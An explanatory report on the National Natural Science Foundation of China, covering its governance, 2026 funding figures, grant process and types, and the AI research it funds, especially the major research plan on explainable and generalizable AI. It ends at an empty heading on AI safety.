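# The National Natural Science Foundation of China and its AI research plans

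## What is the NSFC, and how does it decide what to fund?

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC, 国家自然科学基金委员会) is the state agency that runs China's main fund for basic research. It pays scientists at universities and research institutes for projects in fields from mathematics to medicine, which it selects by competition and peer review. In the early 1980s, 89 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences proposed the fund in a letter to the central leadership, pointing to successful models abroad. The agency opened in February 1986. It now has nine science departments, including one for information sciences and one for interdisciplinary research, according to its 2026 budget (*2026年度部门预算*).

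### Status, money and the 2026 results

The Ministry of Science and Technology manages the NSFC. It kept this role when the government reorganised it in 2023 and moved two of its centres into the NSFC, according to People's Daily's *重新组建科学技术部* (2023). The ministry is under the Central Science and Technology Commission, which reports to the Communist Party's Politburo. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023) describes the commission as the highest authority in science policy since March 2023.

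In its notice to applicants for 2026, *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告*, the NSFC describes itself as working "under the leadership" of the commission. The opening of the previous year's notice, *关于2025年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2025), has no such phrase. The ministry manages the agency, and the party commission sets the policy that both carry out. In July, Li (2026) noted in *王伟中包钢会见国家自然科学基金委主任窦贤康并共同见证签约* that the NSFC's director, Dou Xiankang, also sits in the ministry's party leadership group. He was still director in October, when he opened a China–Europe meeting on basic science (ScienceNet, *第六届中欧基础科学高层战略对话会成功举办*, 2026).

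The NSFC's 2026 budget is 62.94 billion yuan, of which 51.23 billion is new money from the central government. Most of the rest is unspent money from earlier years and contributions from partners in joint funds. The natural science fund itself gets 41.86 billion yuan (about $6 billion), 6.09% more than the NSFC spent on it in 2025. The central government's total payment still fell by 14.89%, mainly because spending fell on large national science and technology projects, whose money the NSFC also handles. In 2025, the NSFC supported 58,800 projects with 37.07 billion yuan (Li, 2026, *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding*).

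Researchers sent 470,561 applications to the main 2026 round. By late August the NSFC had approved 69,563 grants of ten types, according to its results notice, which ScienceNet reprinted as *2026年国家自然科学基金集中接收申请项目评审结果公布* (2026). That is about 31% more than in 2025, by the count in Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). The NSFC gave no success rate. Dividing grants by applications gives 14.8%, slightly below the true rate because some applications were for grant types still under review at the time.

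Young researchers gained most in 2026. Entry-level youth grants rose by 12,046, or 50.1%, and general grants by 3,400, or 14.8%. Adding these increases to the 2025 figures in Jin (2026), *国自然放榜*, gives roughly 36,100 youth grants and 26,400 general grants. In 2025 the success rates were 14.38% for youth grants and 11.56% for general grants, and the NSFC's evaluators complained that both had been falling. Both rates must have risen in 2026, since grants grew faster than applications, but applications have also risen steeply. The NSFC received 316,982 applications in all of 2023, according to Hao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请、评审与资助工作综述*. The main round of 2026 alone drew nearly 50% more.

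### One application, from call to final report

The NSFC starts its yearly cycle in January by publishing a guide to all the main grant types. For general grants, its *国家自然科学基金面上项目管理办法* (2026) requires it to publish the guide at least 30 days before applications open. In 2026, the application window ran from 1 to 20 March.

The NSFC's 2026 project guide, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）*, requires an applicant to have experience of basic research, and either a doctorate, a senior professional title or recommendations from two senior specialists in the same field. The applicant also needs a host institution, which is a university or institute registered with the NSFC. A researcher in mainland China whose employer has not registered can apply through a host institution that agrees, but only for general and entry-level youth grants. Most grant types exclude students who are still working towards a degree.

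Applicants write the proposal online and include a budget, unless the grant is a lump sum, as youth grants are. They may use generative AI to follow the literature and collect references, provided that they check, declare and label the output. The NSFC forbids proposals that an AI system has written outright. The host institution then checks that the application is truthful, complete and lawful, and confirms it in the NSFC's online system.

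NSFC staff first check that applications meet the formal requirements. In 2026, 469,429 of 470,561 applications went on to review. Between April and July, specialists send in written opinions and panels meet. They judge scientific value, originality, social impact, feasibility and the requested budget. At a panel on international cooperation grants in June 2026, the experts heard presentations, asked questions, voted and proposed a sum for each winner, according to ScienceNet's *基金委召开重点国际（地区）合作研究项目评审会议* (2026). The NSFC's executive council approves the awards in August.

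Applicants receive the decision together with the reviewers' opinions. Those who fail can appeal over errors of process, but not over the reviewers' scientific judgement. Winners normally start work the following January and file progress reports, while the host institution administers the money. When the project ends, its leader submits a final report with accounts, and the NSFC publishes the full text online after accepting it. A four-year general grant from the 2026 round will run to December 2030, so the public will not see its final report before 2031.

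The NSFC limits each researcher to a few grants at a time. Researchers with a senior title may have two in total as leader or main member, counting both pending applications and current projects. Those without a senior title may lead one and take part in two. Several types of grant don't count toward these limits, including integration projects, which are the largest grants within a major research plan.

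### The types of grant

The NSFC publishes no single list of grant sizes, but regional award figures give averages. The table uses figures for 2025 awards in Shanghai from the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission, and for 2026 awards in Sichuan from Liu and Liu (2026), *四川省国家自然科学基金获批2785项 经费达12.4亿元*. The two sets agree closely where they overlap. The last two rows show limits the NSFC has announced.

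| Grant | What it pays for | Typical size (yuan) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | A topic of the researcher's own choice | 0.49 million | 4 years |
| Youth (category C) | A first independent project | 0.3 million | 3 years |
| Key | Deeper work in an established direction | 2.2 million | 5 years |
| Major | Several linked topics under one leader | 3.6 million per topic | 5 years |
| Major research plan | One project within a multi-year programme | 1.9 million | Set in the call |
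| Joint fund | Work that an outside partner helps to pay for | 2.6 million | Depends on the fund |
| Special | A topic that a department considers timely | 0.6 million | Set in the call |
| Original exploration | New ideas that ordinary review would probably reject | Up to 1 million a year | 1–3 years |
| Major non-consensus | Important ideas that experts dispute | 1–10 million | Up to 5 years |

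Grant sizes vary widely around these averages. Special projects fund scientific activities as well as research, which probably lowers their average. Major research plans include both small exploratory grants and much larger ones.

Category C is the lowest of three youth grants. Categories B and A are older, more selective grants that were renamed in 2025. They are worth about 2 million and 4 million yuan respectively, according to the Sichuan figures. Category A has a new track for men under 35 and women under 38. In 2026 the NSFC chose 44 people for this track, who could receive 15 years of support, according to *国家自然基金委:今年35岁以下“青A”赛道选拔44人* (Jin, 2026).

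Original exploration grants exist because peer reviewers tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas. The NSFC's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金原创探索计划项目申请指南的通告* (2026) requires applicants to first submit an anonymous outline of at most 2,000 characters. Two prominent experts or two NSFC officials must recommend it, unless it answers a specific call. Major non-consensus projects must be controversial among specialists to qualify. The NSFC's information sciences department invited ideas for these projects until 19 September 2026. It plans to pay in stages, increasing the sums as the work advances, and does not count the grants towards the personal limit.

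### Who chooses the topic

Researchers choose their own topics for general and youth grants, but the NSFC asks them to label each proposal either "free exploration", which starts from curiosity, or "goal-oriented", which starts from an economic or national need. The label affects how reviewers read a proposal, and the NSFC is testing separate review for the two groups in general, key and entry-level youth grants.

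In a call, by contrast, the NSFC lists the questions it wants answered and, usually, the number and size of the grants, and applicants fit their proposals to the list. Major research plans and special projects use such calls. In joint funds, a province, ministry or company contributes money and has a say in the research directions. When Inner Mongolia renewed its membership of a regional joint fund in July 2026, Dou promised research on the needs of the region's industries.

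In a June 2026 article, *新思想指引科技强国建设新征程丨提升基础研究和原始创新能力 为建设科技强国打牢根基*, Dou describes the policy as walking on "two legs", free exploration and goal-oriented research. The goal-oriented research includes working backwards from "chokepoint" technologies, for which China depends on foreign suppliers, to the unsolved science behind them. Dou also wants more money for risky original work.

The Shanghai awards give a rough estimate of how much of its spending the NSFC directs to topics it sets. General and entry-level youth grants made up 83% of the city's awards in 2025 and 47% of the money. Major projects, major research plans, joint funds and special projects together made up 9% of the awards and 18% of the money. Most of the remainder went to key projects, senior youth grants, research groups and centres. Shanghai has unusually strong universities and may not match the country, but these figures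 suggest that the NSFC prescribes topics for a minority of its spending. Calls on AI are part of that minority, so a count of calls alone leaves out the AI research that scientists propose themselves under general and youth grants.

### Lobbying of reviewers

Because careers depend on these awards, some applicants or their friends contact likely reviewers before a decision. This is known in Chinese as 打招呼, "to say hello", and the NSFC calls it a stubborn disease. The NSFC had already begun its campaign against lobbying when it issued the notice for 2025. Wen (2026), in *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉*, reported that the NSFC promised in its 2026 guide to turn the measures that had worked into permanent rules, with stricter discipline for reviewers and severe punishment. At the June panel on international grants, a supervision team watched the whole review.

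In its first batch of misconduct cases for 2026, the NSFC (2026) named a researcher at a Shanghai university who had lobbied potential reviewers on behalf of other applicants between 2021 and 2024, through four rounds of review. It barred the researcher from applying for or reviewing grants for five years, starting in May 2025. This single case is evidence that the NSFC enforces its rule against lobbying, but not of how common lobbying is or whether it has declined.

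### What outsiders can see

The NSFC publishes its yearly guide and many separate calls openly, but it releases the text of some calls only through its application system. It announced eight such calls on 30 September 2026, according to ScienceNet's *自然科学基金委发布8个项目申请指南* (2026). Two have AI in their titles: a major programme of the Shenzhen joint fund for AI, and youth projects that combine AI with energy science. Applicants get accounts through a host institution, so a journalist or a foreign researcher would normally see only the title of such a call, not its topics, number of grants or funding amounts.

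Awards are harder to track than calls for proposals. The results notice of August 2026 contains totals but no list of projects. The NSFC sends each host institution a list of its own successful and unsuccessful applications, and applicants receive the reviewers' opinions. Provinces and cities, such as Sichuan and Shanghai, sometimes release counts by grant type but not the subject of each project. For original exploration grants, though, the NSFC promises to publish basic details of every award and the names of any experts who recommended the project.

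The fullest public record of a project is its final report, which is published at the end on the NSFC's knowledge platform and on a national site for research reports. Papers provide earlier information, because grant holders must cite the NSFC and the project number in them and deposit them in the NSFC's open repository. Neither source covers rejected proposals, and the final report is the project leader's own account of the work. For recent AI calls, the planned topics and funding amounts are often public years before outsiders can read what the funded researchers did.

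## What does the plan for explainable and generalizable AI pay for?

The major research plan "Explainable and Generalizable Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Methods" (可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划) is the NSFC's multi-year programme on the foundations of AI. It pays for mathematical research on deep learning, new kinds of AI model, and uses of AI in science and engineering. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, uses large sets of examples to train neural networks, which are layered mathematical functions with up to billions of adjustable numbers (parameters). The NSFC has invited applications to the plan every year since 2022. In January 2026 it was one of 17 major research plans open to applicants, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026).

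### Aims and organisation

The NSFC explained its reasons most fully in its 2022 call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022). It credited deep learning with important breakthroughs but listed several weaknesses. People cannot easily explain what a trained network does. Inputs with small deliberate changes, known as adversarial examples, can make it fail. Training takes a great deal of data and computing power, and the theory behind deep learning is thin. The NSFC wanted to open the "black box" by merging rules with learning. Its formal statement of aims, which has hardly changed in five calls, lists only poor robustness, poor explainability and strong dependence on data.

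The NSFC divides the plan into three core problems:

- the principles of deep learning, including how results depend on hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training
- new methods that combine rules with learning and do not need large amounts of labelled data
- applications in science, backed by open databases and libraries of physical models and algorithms

"Generalizable" (可通用) means that one method should work across many fields and kinds of data, such as speech, images and video. In the English version of the 2023 call, the NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023), the translator points out that 通用 is also part of the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. The NSFC does not set that as a goal in any of the five calls.

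The plan is also meant to support China's 主导地位 in a new round of international competition in science and technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated this phrase as "leading position" in the 2023 call but used "dominant" in the 2025 call, the NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025). The Chinese phrase is identical in the 2022, 2024 and 2026 calls, so the difference probably comes from the translators rather than a harder line at the NSFC.

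The NSFC's interdisciplinary department runs the plan. An expert steering group and a management group organise a yearly meeting, which every project leader must attend. Applicants need a senior professional title, which excludes most early-career researchers. Applicants file under the code T01, which the department uses for the science of matter. The department also has a separate code, T02, for intelligence science and manufacturing, according to ScienceNet's *基金委交叉科学部征集2027年度重大类型项目立项建议* (2026).

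The five calls do not include the plan's approval date, its overall budget or the names of steering group members. The 2022 call was probably the first, because in it the NSFC justified the plan at more length than in later calls and mentioned no earlier grants.

### What "explainable" means here

可解释 can also mean "interpretable", and the NSFC does not define it in the calls. The topics it lists cover three different kinds of explanation.

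Mathematical theory explains the method in general. A theorem might show how the error of a certain type of network falls as training data grows. That would help people who design networks, but a patient could not use it to learn why a network had flagged their scan.

In 2022 the NSFC wanted to combine machine learning with symbolic computing, in which a program manipulates explicit statements by fixed rules, so people can read each step. By 2025 it was asking for systems that combine logic with deep learning to prove theorems automatically. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, which gives the user good reason to trust it, but the check doesn't show how the neural network found the proof.

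In its 2026 call, the NSFC asked for generative models whose outputs strictly obey conservation laws and boundary conditions, and for networks with built-in geometric symmetry. For example, if a network f outlines a tumour in an image x, rotating the image should rotate the outline with it. In symbols, f(gx) = g f(x), where g is the rotation. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples, so building it in can reduce the data the network needs. The NSFC wanted teams to rebuild at least three current types of network module in this way and clearly beat the originals with a similar number of parameters.

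Mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, starts with an existing model. Researchers record the activity of its internal units, look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and alter those patterns to test whether the output changes as they predicted. This lets them investigate questions about that specific model, such as which clue it used to reach an answer. The NSFC does not name this approach in any of the five calls, though some topics could include it, such as the 2025 topic on the mechanisms behind multi-step reasoning in large models. The plan strongly favours general theory and new systems designed to be easier to explain, and neither helps much with inspecting a large model already in use.

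### The theory of why networks learn

For the principles of deep learning, the NSFC wants an approximation theory, a theory of generalization error and a convergence theory for optimization. These correspond to a standard way of dividing up a trained network's error. Let R(f) be the average error of a function f over all the data it might meet, and define four functions:

- f\* is the best possible function.
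- f₁ is the best function that the chosen network design can express.
- f₂ is the function of that design that best fits the training examples.
- f₃ is the function that training actually produces.

The excess error then splits into three parts:

R(f₃) − R(f\*) = (R(f₁) − R(f\*)) + (R(f₂) − R(f₁)) + (R(f₃) − R(f₂))

From left to right, these are the approximation error, the generalization error (statisticians often call this part the estimation error) and the optimization error.

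A straight line can stand in for a network in a simple example. Suppose the true relation is y = x² for x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. More data and longer training cannot reduce this approximation error, because no straight line fits a curve exactly. Fitting a line to five noisy points will give a slightly different line, which adds generalization error. Stopping the fitting too early usually adds optimization error.

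In deep networks the three errors are harder to separate. A large network can usually fit its training data in many different ways, and the training settings influence which one it ends up with. Optimization therefore affects how well the network does on new data, and a theory that treats the errors one at a time will not account for this.

### The edge of stability

One such phenomenon is the "edge of stability", which the NSFC listed as a topic in its 2024 call, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南*, and again in 2025. It concerns gradient descent, the basic training procedure, which lowers the loss (the measure of error on the training data) by repeatedly stepping downhill. Each step equals the slope multiplied by a step size, η. The sharpness, λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and it measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction.

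Near the bottom of a valley, the loss in that direction is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom. The slope is λx, so one step moves x to x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x. The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, so a positive λ must be less than 2/η.

With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. If the sharpness is 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so the procedure overshoots the bottom but lands half as far from it. If the sharpness is 250, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so the procedure moves further away every time.

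Standard convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below this limit. But in experiments that use the whole training set at every step, the sharpness often rises to about 2/η and stays close to it. The loss jumps up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. With η = 0.01 the sharpness settles near 200, and with η = 0.005 it would settle near 400. The step size therefore helps determine which solution the network reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. The rule is less exact for large models, because developers train them on small random batches and with more complicated procedures.

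### Five calls and their planned sums

The plan offers three sizes of grant. Cultivation projects are for exploratory work, key support projects are for teams with established results, and integration projects combine several lines of work towards one large result. The sums below are direct costs, which cover equipment, operations and labour.

| Call | Cultivation (yuan each) | Key support (yuan each) | Integration (yuan each) | Planned total (yuan) |
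|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 at 0.8 million | 6–8 at 3 million | None | 34–44 million |
| 2023 | 25–30 at 0.8 million | 6–8 at 3 million | None | 38–48 million |
| 2024 | About 25 at up to 0.8 million | About 6 at 3 million | None | Up to about 38 million |
| 2025 | About 15 at 0.4 million | About 6 at 3 million | About 3 at 8–12 million | 48–60 million |
| 2026 | None | About 5 at 2 million | About 4 at 3–5 million | 22–30 million |

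In total, the NSFC planned 121 to 135 grants worth roughly 180–220 million yuan (about $25–31 million), though the amount it actually awarded may differ. This is small compared with its other spending. The 2026 grants, which run for three years, come to less than 0.1% of the natural science fund's budget for 2026 alone.

The total is close to what the same department now plans for new programmes. In July 2026 it invited ideas for major research plans with a budget of 200 million yuan each, to run from 2028 to 2035, ScienceNet reported. If the AI plan had a similar budget and also lasts eight years, it has committed most of its money and will finish in 2029, when the 2026 grants end. The NSFC's changes to the mix of grants fit this. In 2025 it halved the size of cultivation grants, which made them smaller than an average general grant, and in 2026 it dropped them. Integration projects made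 up at least half of the planned money in both years.

The maximum integration grant fell from 12 million yuan in 2025 to 5 million in 2026. The 2025 maximum matched what another major research plan, on the science of flight, had offered for an integration project in 2024, according to a notice from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics.

The NSFC may not fund every topic it lists in a call. In 2026 it listed seven topics for about five key support grants, and in 2025 it listed nine for about six. Unless it awarded more grants than planned, some topics went unfunded each year.

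### From differential equations to aircraft engines

In 2022 the NSFC focused on theory and scientific computing. Its cultivation topics included what networks can represent, how they behave during training, and how machine learning can solve differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or air pressure change. Safety and privacy were also cultivation topics, and remained so until 2024. One key support topic was a general algorithm that would need at least 10,000 times fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. The NSFC did not repeat this target in later calls.

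In 2023 the plan added drug design, neural networks for graph-shaped data such as molecules, and brain-inspired AI. Researchers in brain-inspired AI design artificial neurons with features of biological ones, such as dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals. The NSFC moved brain-inspired AI up to key support grants in 2024 and 2025 but left it out in 2026.

Large models first got their own topic in 2024. The NSFC wanted theory to explain scaling laws (the regular improvements that come with more parameters, data and computing power) and why models reason better when they write out intermediate steps. It also added an open category that year for ideas outside its list. In 2025 it dropped the separate topic for differential equations and introduced its first three integration projects. One was for a large model that keeps memory separate from reasoning. The team had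 to train it from scratch, with at least 7 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens (word fragments). The other two were for structural metals and an operating system that adapts together with AI models and their physical surroundings.

This shift is hard to reconcile with the plan's original diagnosis, because large models need even more data and computing power than the networks the NSFC criticised in 2022. The NSFC now treats large models partly as something to explain and partly as a tool for other research.

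For 2026 the NSFC chose four integration topics: training dynamics and new network architectures, world models, disease diagnosis from tissue samples, and the development of aircraft and space engines. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Three of the four topics have precedents in earlier calls. The NSFC has funded work on training dynamics since 2022, when it also offered key support grants for simulating combustion in aerospace engines. The world-model topic resembles a 2025 topic on simulations that follow physical principles. The diagnosis topic has no direct precedent; the closest is a 2025 topic on large models for rare diseases.

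Most of the 2026 key support topics were also scientific. They included quantum calculations for systems of many electrons, imaging at extreme scales, and the design of stellarators, which are fusion reactors that confine hot plasma with twisted magnetic fields. Applications in science, the third core problem, have gradually come to dominate the plan.

### The 2026 targets

The NSFC attached many numbers to the 2026 topics:

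- **Training dynamics:** The team must test its account of scaling laws on models with at least a billion parameters. It must also train a new architecture on at least 30 billion tokens and show that it outperforms the standard Transformer design, on which most language models build.
- **World models:** The model must generate at least 180 seconds of continuous interactive video and break key physical constraints, such as energy conservation, at most 5% of the time. A system that uses it to control robots or other agents must succeed in at least 85% of attempts on three or more types of task.
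- **Pathology:** The team must build a database of 500,000 patients from at least 100 centres, train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and validate the results in at least 100 medical institutions.
- **Engines:** The team must build at least three prototype engines with different levels of thrust.

Meeting some of these targets would prove more than meeting others. A new architecture that outperforms others after training on 30 billion tokens has been tested only at a small scale. Leading models train on trillions, and an early advantage can disappear at larger scale. The difficulty of the 85% target for world models depends on the tasks, which the NSFC does not specify. The NSFC also expects the team to build its own benchmark for physical consistency, so the 5% limit could be easy or hard to meet.

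The pathology target is more concrete, but the grant cannot pay for all of the work. A grant of 3–5 million yuan comes to 6–10 yuan per patient, before any spending on computing. The same sum would cover little of the cost of three engine prototypes. The NSFC requires integration teams to already have a good research basis, and in these two cases it is probably adding money to projects financed largely by hospitals, companies or other state programmes.

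### When results are due

Almost all of the plan's projects are still running. If the NSFC kept to its schedule, only the 20–25 cultivation projects from the 2022 call have finished, in December 2025. The first key support projects and the cultivation projects from 2023 run until 31 December 2026. Final reports on the larger grants should therefore appear in 2027 at the earliest, and those on the integration projects not before 2030. The NSFC did not say in its later calls how many grants it had made in earlier rounds or what the teams had found. Until the final reports come out, outsiders must rely mainly on papers, which leave out projects that produced nothing worth publishing.

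## What other AI research does the NSFC fund?

Most AI researchers who get NSFC money probably never apply to the major research plan, which was expected to fund at most 135 grants in its first five calls. They can propose their own topics under the NSFC's code for AI, F06, or answer narrower calls from its departments. The NSFC also runs several national research programmes for the state, under different rules from those for its own grants.

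### The code for AI

Every applicant chooses a code for the proposal's field. According to ScienceNet, the NSFC created a top-level code for AI in 2018 in response to the government's national AI plan. Before that, AI researchers applied under related subjects such as automation.

The code determines which NSFC staff handle a proposal and which specialists they ask to review it. AI proposals now compete mainly with each other. The field has its own programme director, Wu Guozheng, one of the nine NSFC staff who wrote *Acceptance and Funding Status of Artificial Intelligence Discipline Projects* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Six of the nine are academics on loan or in temporary posts, so working researchers help to run the system that funds their field. The NSFC reported that in 2022 its information sciences department, which includes AI, sent each general, youth and key proposal to five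 reviewers. Proposals for the two senior youth grants needed seven and nine reviewers.

A second article by Xie and colleagues, *国家自然科学基金人工智能领域数据分析与研究热点变化* (2025), compares AI funding in 2018 and 2024. Applications grew to 2.06 times their 2018 level, but the number of grants grew to only 1.46 times and total funding to 1.55 times. Grants per application therefore fell by about 29%, while the average grant grew by only 6%.

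Some of the growth may come from relabelling, since 2018 was the code's first year and the NSFC reorganised its codes in 2020. The F06 figures also leave out AI research under other codes. The major research plan uses T01, for example, and a 2024 call on AI in business required a code for business management.

### Zhou Zhihua's group

Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, led the first innovation research group that the NSFC funded under the AI code. Innovation research group grants support established teams. Zhou applied in 2019, and work on the project, titled "Machine Learning for Open and Dynamic Environments", began in 2020.

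Classical machine learning assumes that the world stays as it was in the training data. A model trained only on pictures of cats and dogs will label a fox as one or the other. A model that monitors pollution will make errors if a new source appears or a shift in climate alters how pollutants spread. Zhou's team divided the problem into four parts: learning from few examples, coping with changes in the data, updating the model continually, and gathering information by interacting with people and the environment.

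One reported result concerns "dynamic regret", a measure of how well a system keeps up with change. Suppose a system makes T forecasts. At step t it chooses x_t and then suffers a loss f_t(x_t). Its dynamic regret compares its total loss with that of a reference sequence u_t, such as the best choice at each step:

Regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

The more the reference sequence moves, the harder it is to follow. If P is the total distance it moves, an older guarantee for a simple forecaster grows linearly with P, like √T × (1 + P). The best possible guarantee grows like √(T × (1 + P)).

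With 10,000 forecasts and P = 99, and ignoring constants, the older limit on regret is 10,000 and the better one is 1,000. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, the older limit is worthless because the total loss can't exceed 10,000 anyway. The better one limits the average excess loss to 0.1. One way to achieve this without knowing P in advance is to run several forecasters at once, some quick to adapt and some slow, and give more weight to those with the smallest losses so far.

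According to ScienceNet, Zhou's team developed an optimal method of this kind that overcame the "linear growth" of error, which most likely refers to the difference between these two guarantees. The team also reports developing a theory of learning with unknown classes, solving a 20-year-old problem in identifying causes, and exponentially improving the computing efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

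These claims come from the team. The article first appeared on a newspaper page devoted to the NSFC and cites no papers, so readers cannot easily match each claim to a theorem. It also credits the team with a breakthrough in an unnamed state project and a partnership with an unnamed company.

The group's history is better evidence of what long-term funding can do. Zhou got an entry-level youth grant around 2000, when few people worked on machine learning, and a senior youth grant in 2003. He believes he might have had to move to a more fashionable field without NSFC support. His team began working on open environments around 2012, and in 2016 the president of the main American AI association cited the team's work in a conference address. The group grant extended a line of research that was already recognized internationally.

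### Calls from the departments

The information sciences department was already seeking explainable AI two years before the major research plan's first call. Its call, *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* (2020), offered original exploration grants for AI that deals with complex systems. The department criticized deep neural networks as unexplainable and proposed using ideas from physics, chemistry and mathematics instead.

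The department wanted models that represent a system at several scales, including the "mesoscale" between single components and the whole. In a chemical reactor, for instance, particles form clusters that affect how the whole reactor behaves. If a model included these clusters, an engineer could find a physical reason for its predictions. The three topics were representing data at several scales, building the models, and predicting sudden changes in a system's behaviour. The department planned to award up to 10 grants, each worth at most 1 million yuan a year for one to three years, for a maximum total of 30 million yuan.

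The management sciences department studies the effects of AI on organisations. In 2024 it called for research on generative AI in business, with about five grants averaging 2 million yuan over four years. The five topics were:

- digital agents that deal with customers, including how to keep them in line with human values
- the value of skilled workers when AI makes knowledge cheaper to produce
- company accounts, where AI can speed up reporting but also spread false or biased information
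- the development of new products by people and AI together
- personalised marketing

In September 2026 the NSFC announced original exploration grants for the "economics of AI", according to ScienceNet's *基金委发布7个项目申报指南* (2026). The announcement does not name the department in charge, but the management sciences department normally handles economics. The engineering and materials department followed with its youth call on AI and energy science. Neither call's text is public, but the NSFC's general rules for original exploration suggest that an economics grant could be up to 3 million yuan.

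These are small programmes by the NSFC's standards. In 2025 the information sciences department alone published ten topics for major projects and planned to fund six, at up to 15 million yuan each. The maximum total of 90 million yuan is three times that of the 2020 AI call, though not all the topics were about AI. One was about using data to warn of natural disasters.

### Joint funds

Partners can pay for most of a joint fund. In 2019, three state-owned companies in electronics and oil put 198 million yuan into the NSFC's fund for business innovation, four times the NSFC's own 49.5 million, according to *关于发布国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金2019年度项目指南的通告* (2019). In a 2026 call from the same fund, integration projects average 10 million yuan over four years.

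The NSFC now has a joint fund for AI with Shenzhen, a centre of China's electronics industry. The fund's 2026 call is not public either, but a 2024 joint call with the city on mathematics and AI gives an idea of what such a partner may want. One topic was a large model to guide a robot during brain surgery. The team had to compress the model to use at least 30% less memory, make it 15–30% faster, and test it in a Chinese-made operating room. Researchers would need new mathematics for the compression, but the NSFC and the city set the targets for a particular product.

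### National programmes under NSFC management

In November 2026 the NSFC called for project applications to five national programmes, according to ScienceNet's *基金委发布5个重点专项2026年度项目申报指南* (2026). One is "Mathematical and Physical Foundations of AI" (人工智能的数理基础). The other four cover mathematics, mechanics, states of matter and catalysis. All five belong to the National Key R&D Programme, a state scheme for research with set goals, and the NSFC is responsible for them.

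Teams have much less freedom here than with a general grant. They must meet every target for their chosen topic, and a ministry, province or other approved body must recommend them. Project leaders must spend at least six months a year on the work. Both companies and universities can apply. For some urgent problems, the state can open the competition to leaders of any age or qualification, involve the eventual user and assess the winner at fixed milestones. The AI programme's topics and funding amounts are again listed only in an application system, which accepts proposals from 13 November to 8 December 2026.

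The NSFC also manages the national major project on brain science and brain-inspired research (脑科学与类脑研究). Its March 2026 call has at least 32 numbered topics, normally with one project for each, and every project must finish by December 2030. Part of the programme concerns AI modelled on the brain, a subject that the major research plan dropped from its 2026 call, but the public notice does not list the topics.

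### The separate programme for "New Generation AI"

"New Generation AI" (新一代人工智能) is also a national major project, but the NSFC does not run it. The Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) used to issue its calls for proposals. The programme now has its own office, which selects projects after their leaders defend them before experts.

Its goals are also much broader than the NSFC's. The first 2026 call aims for world-leading AI theory, technology and applications, a complete industry, and wider use of AI in the economy, society and national defence. All six tasks in that call nevertheless concern AI for scientific research:

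- AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyse results
- tools to prepare data in ten disciplines
- a supply of data from large research facilities
- storage for scientific computing
- software that runs on different Chinese chips
- tools to detect and correct false scientific claims by AI

The agents must complete at least 95% of their main tasks, attract at least 30,000 researchers as users and contribute to at least five scientific breakthroughs within two years. No NSFC call on AI described here has similar targets. The NSFC's most demanding targets, in the major research plan, are for prototypes and tests rather than mass use.

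| | Foundations of AI | Brain science | New Generation AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | NSFC | NSFC | Its own office |
| Call | November 2026 | March 2026 | First call of 2026 |
| Planned projects | Not public | At least 32, if every topic gets one | Up to 43 |
| Time limit | Not public | December 2030 | 2 years |
| Money from other sources | Required for some projects | Expected, with no general ratio | At least 4 yuan per yuan from the state |

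The call for "New Generation AI" omits the state's contribution, so it cannot be compared with the NSFC's. Under the matching rule, a team that wants 5 million yuan from the state must raise 20 million elsewhere, which favours teams backed by companies or local governments. Researchers with an NSFC general grant, such as mathematicians, do not need such a partner.

The two routes compete for senior scientists. The rules for the programme's 2027 call, published on 27 November 2026, normally limit researchers to two large projects in total, including both those they hold and those they are applying for. Leading an NSFC major project counts towards this limit.

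### Basic research or applications

Zhou worries that applied work is crowding out basic research in machine learning. Basic research is harder to enter and slower to produce results, he told the newspaper, so many teams prefer to adapt existing methods to a particular use. He points out that today's applications depend on earlier advances in basic methods, such as backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust a network's parameters. Zhou works on basic methods himself, so he has a stake in the issue. But the NSFC also wrote, in a 2024 call on data science and AI, that China's basic AI research generally lacked major original results.

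The Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a more favourable view of the major research plan. Its note on the 2025 call says the plan funds cutting-edge basic research on several approaches to AI and subsidises new uses in physics, health and materials. There is also a case for combining basic research with applications. In 2020 the NSFC argued that work on physical systems could lead to better AI theory, because those systems have known laws that can be built into a model. Zhou's team includes theorists and applied researchers, who test new methods and bring back problems that existing theory cannot solve.

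The calls with public topics do lean towards applications, from marketing to surgery, but they are probably a small part of the NSFC's AI funding. Zhou's complaint is mainly about what researchers work on when they can choose their own topics. More money for general grants under F06 would not change what they choose, but a directed programme on the foundations of AI could, if its topics are as theoretical as its title.

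## How much of this concerns AI safety and trustworthiness?

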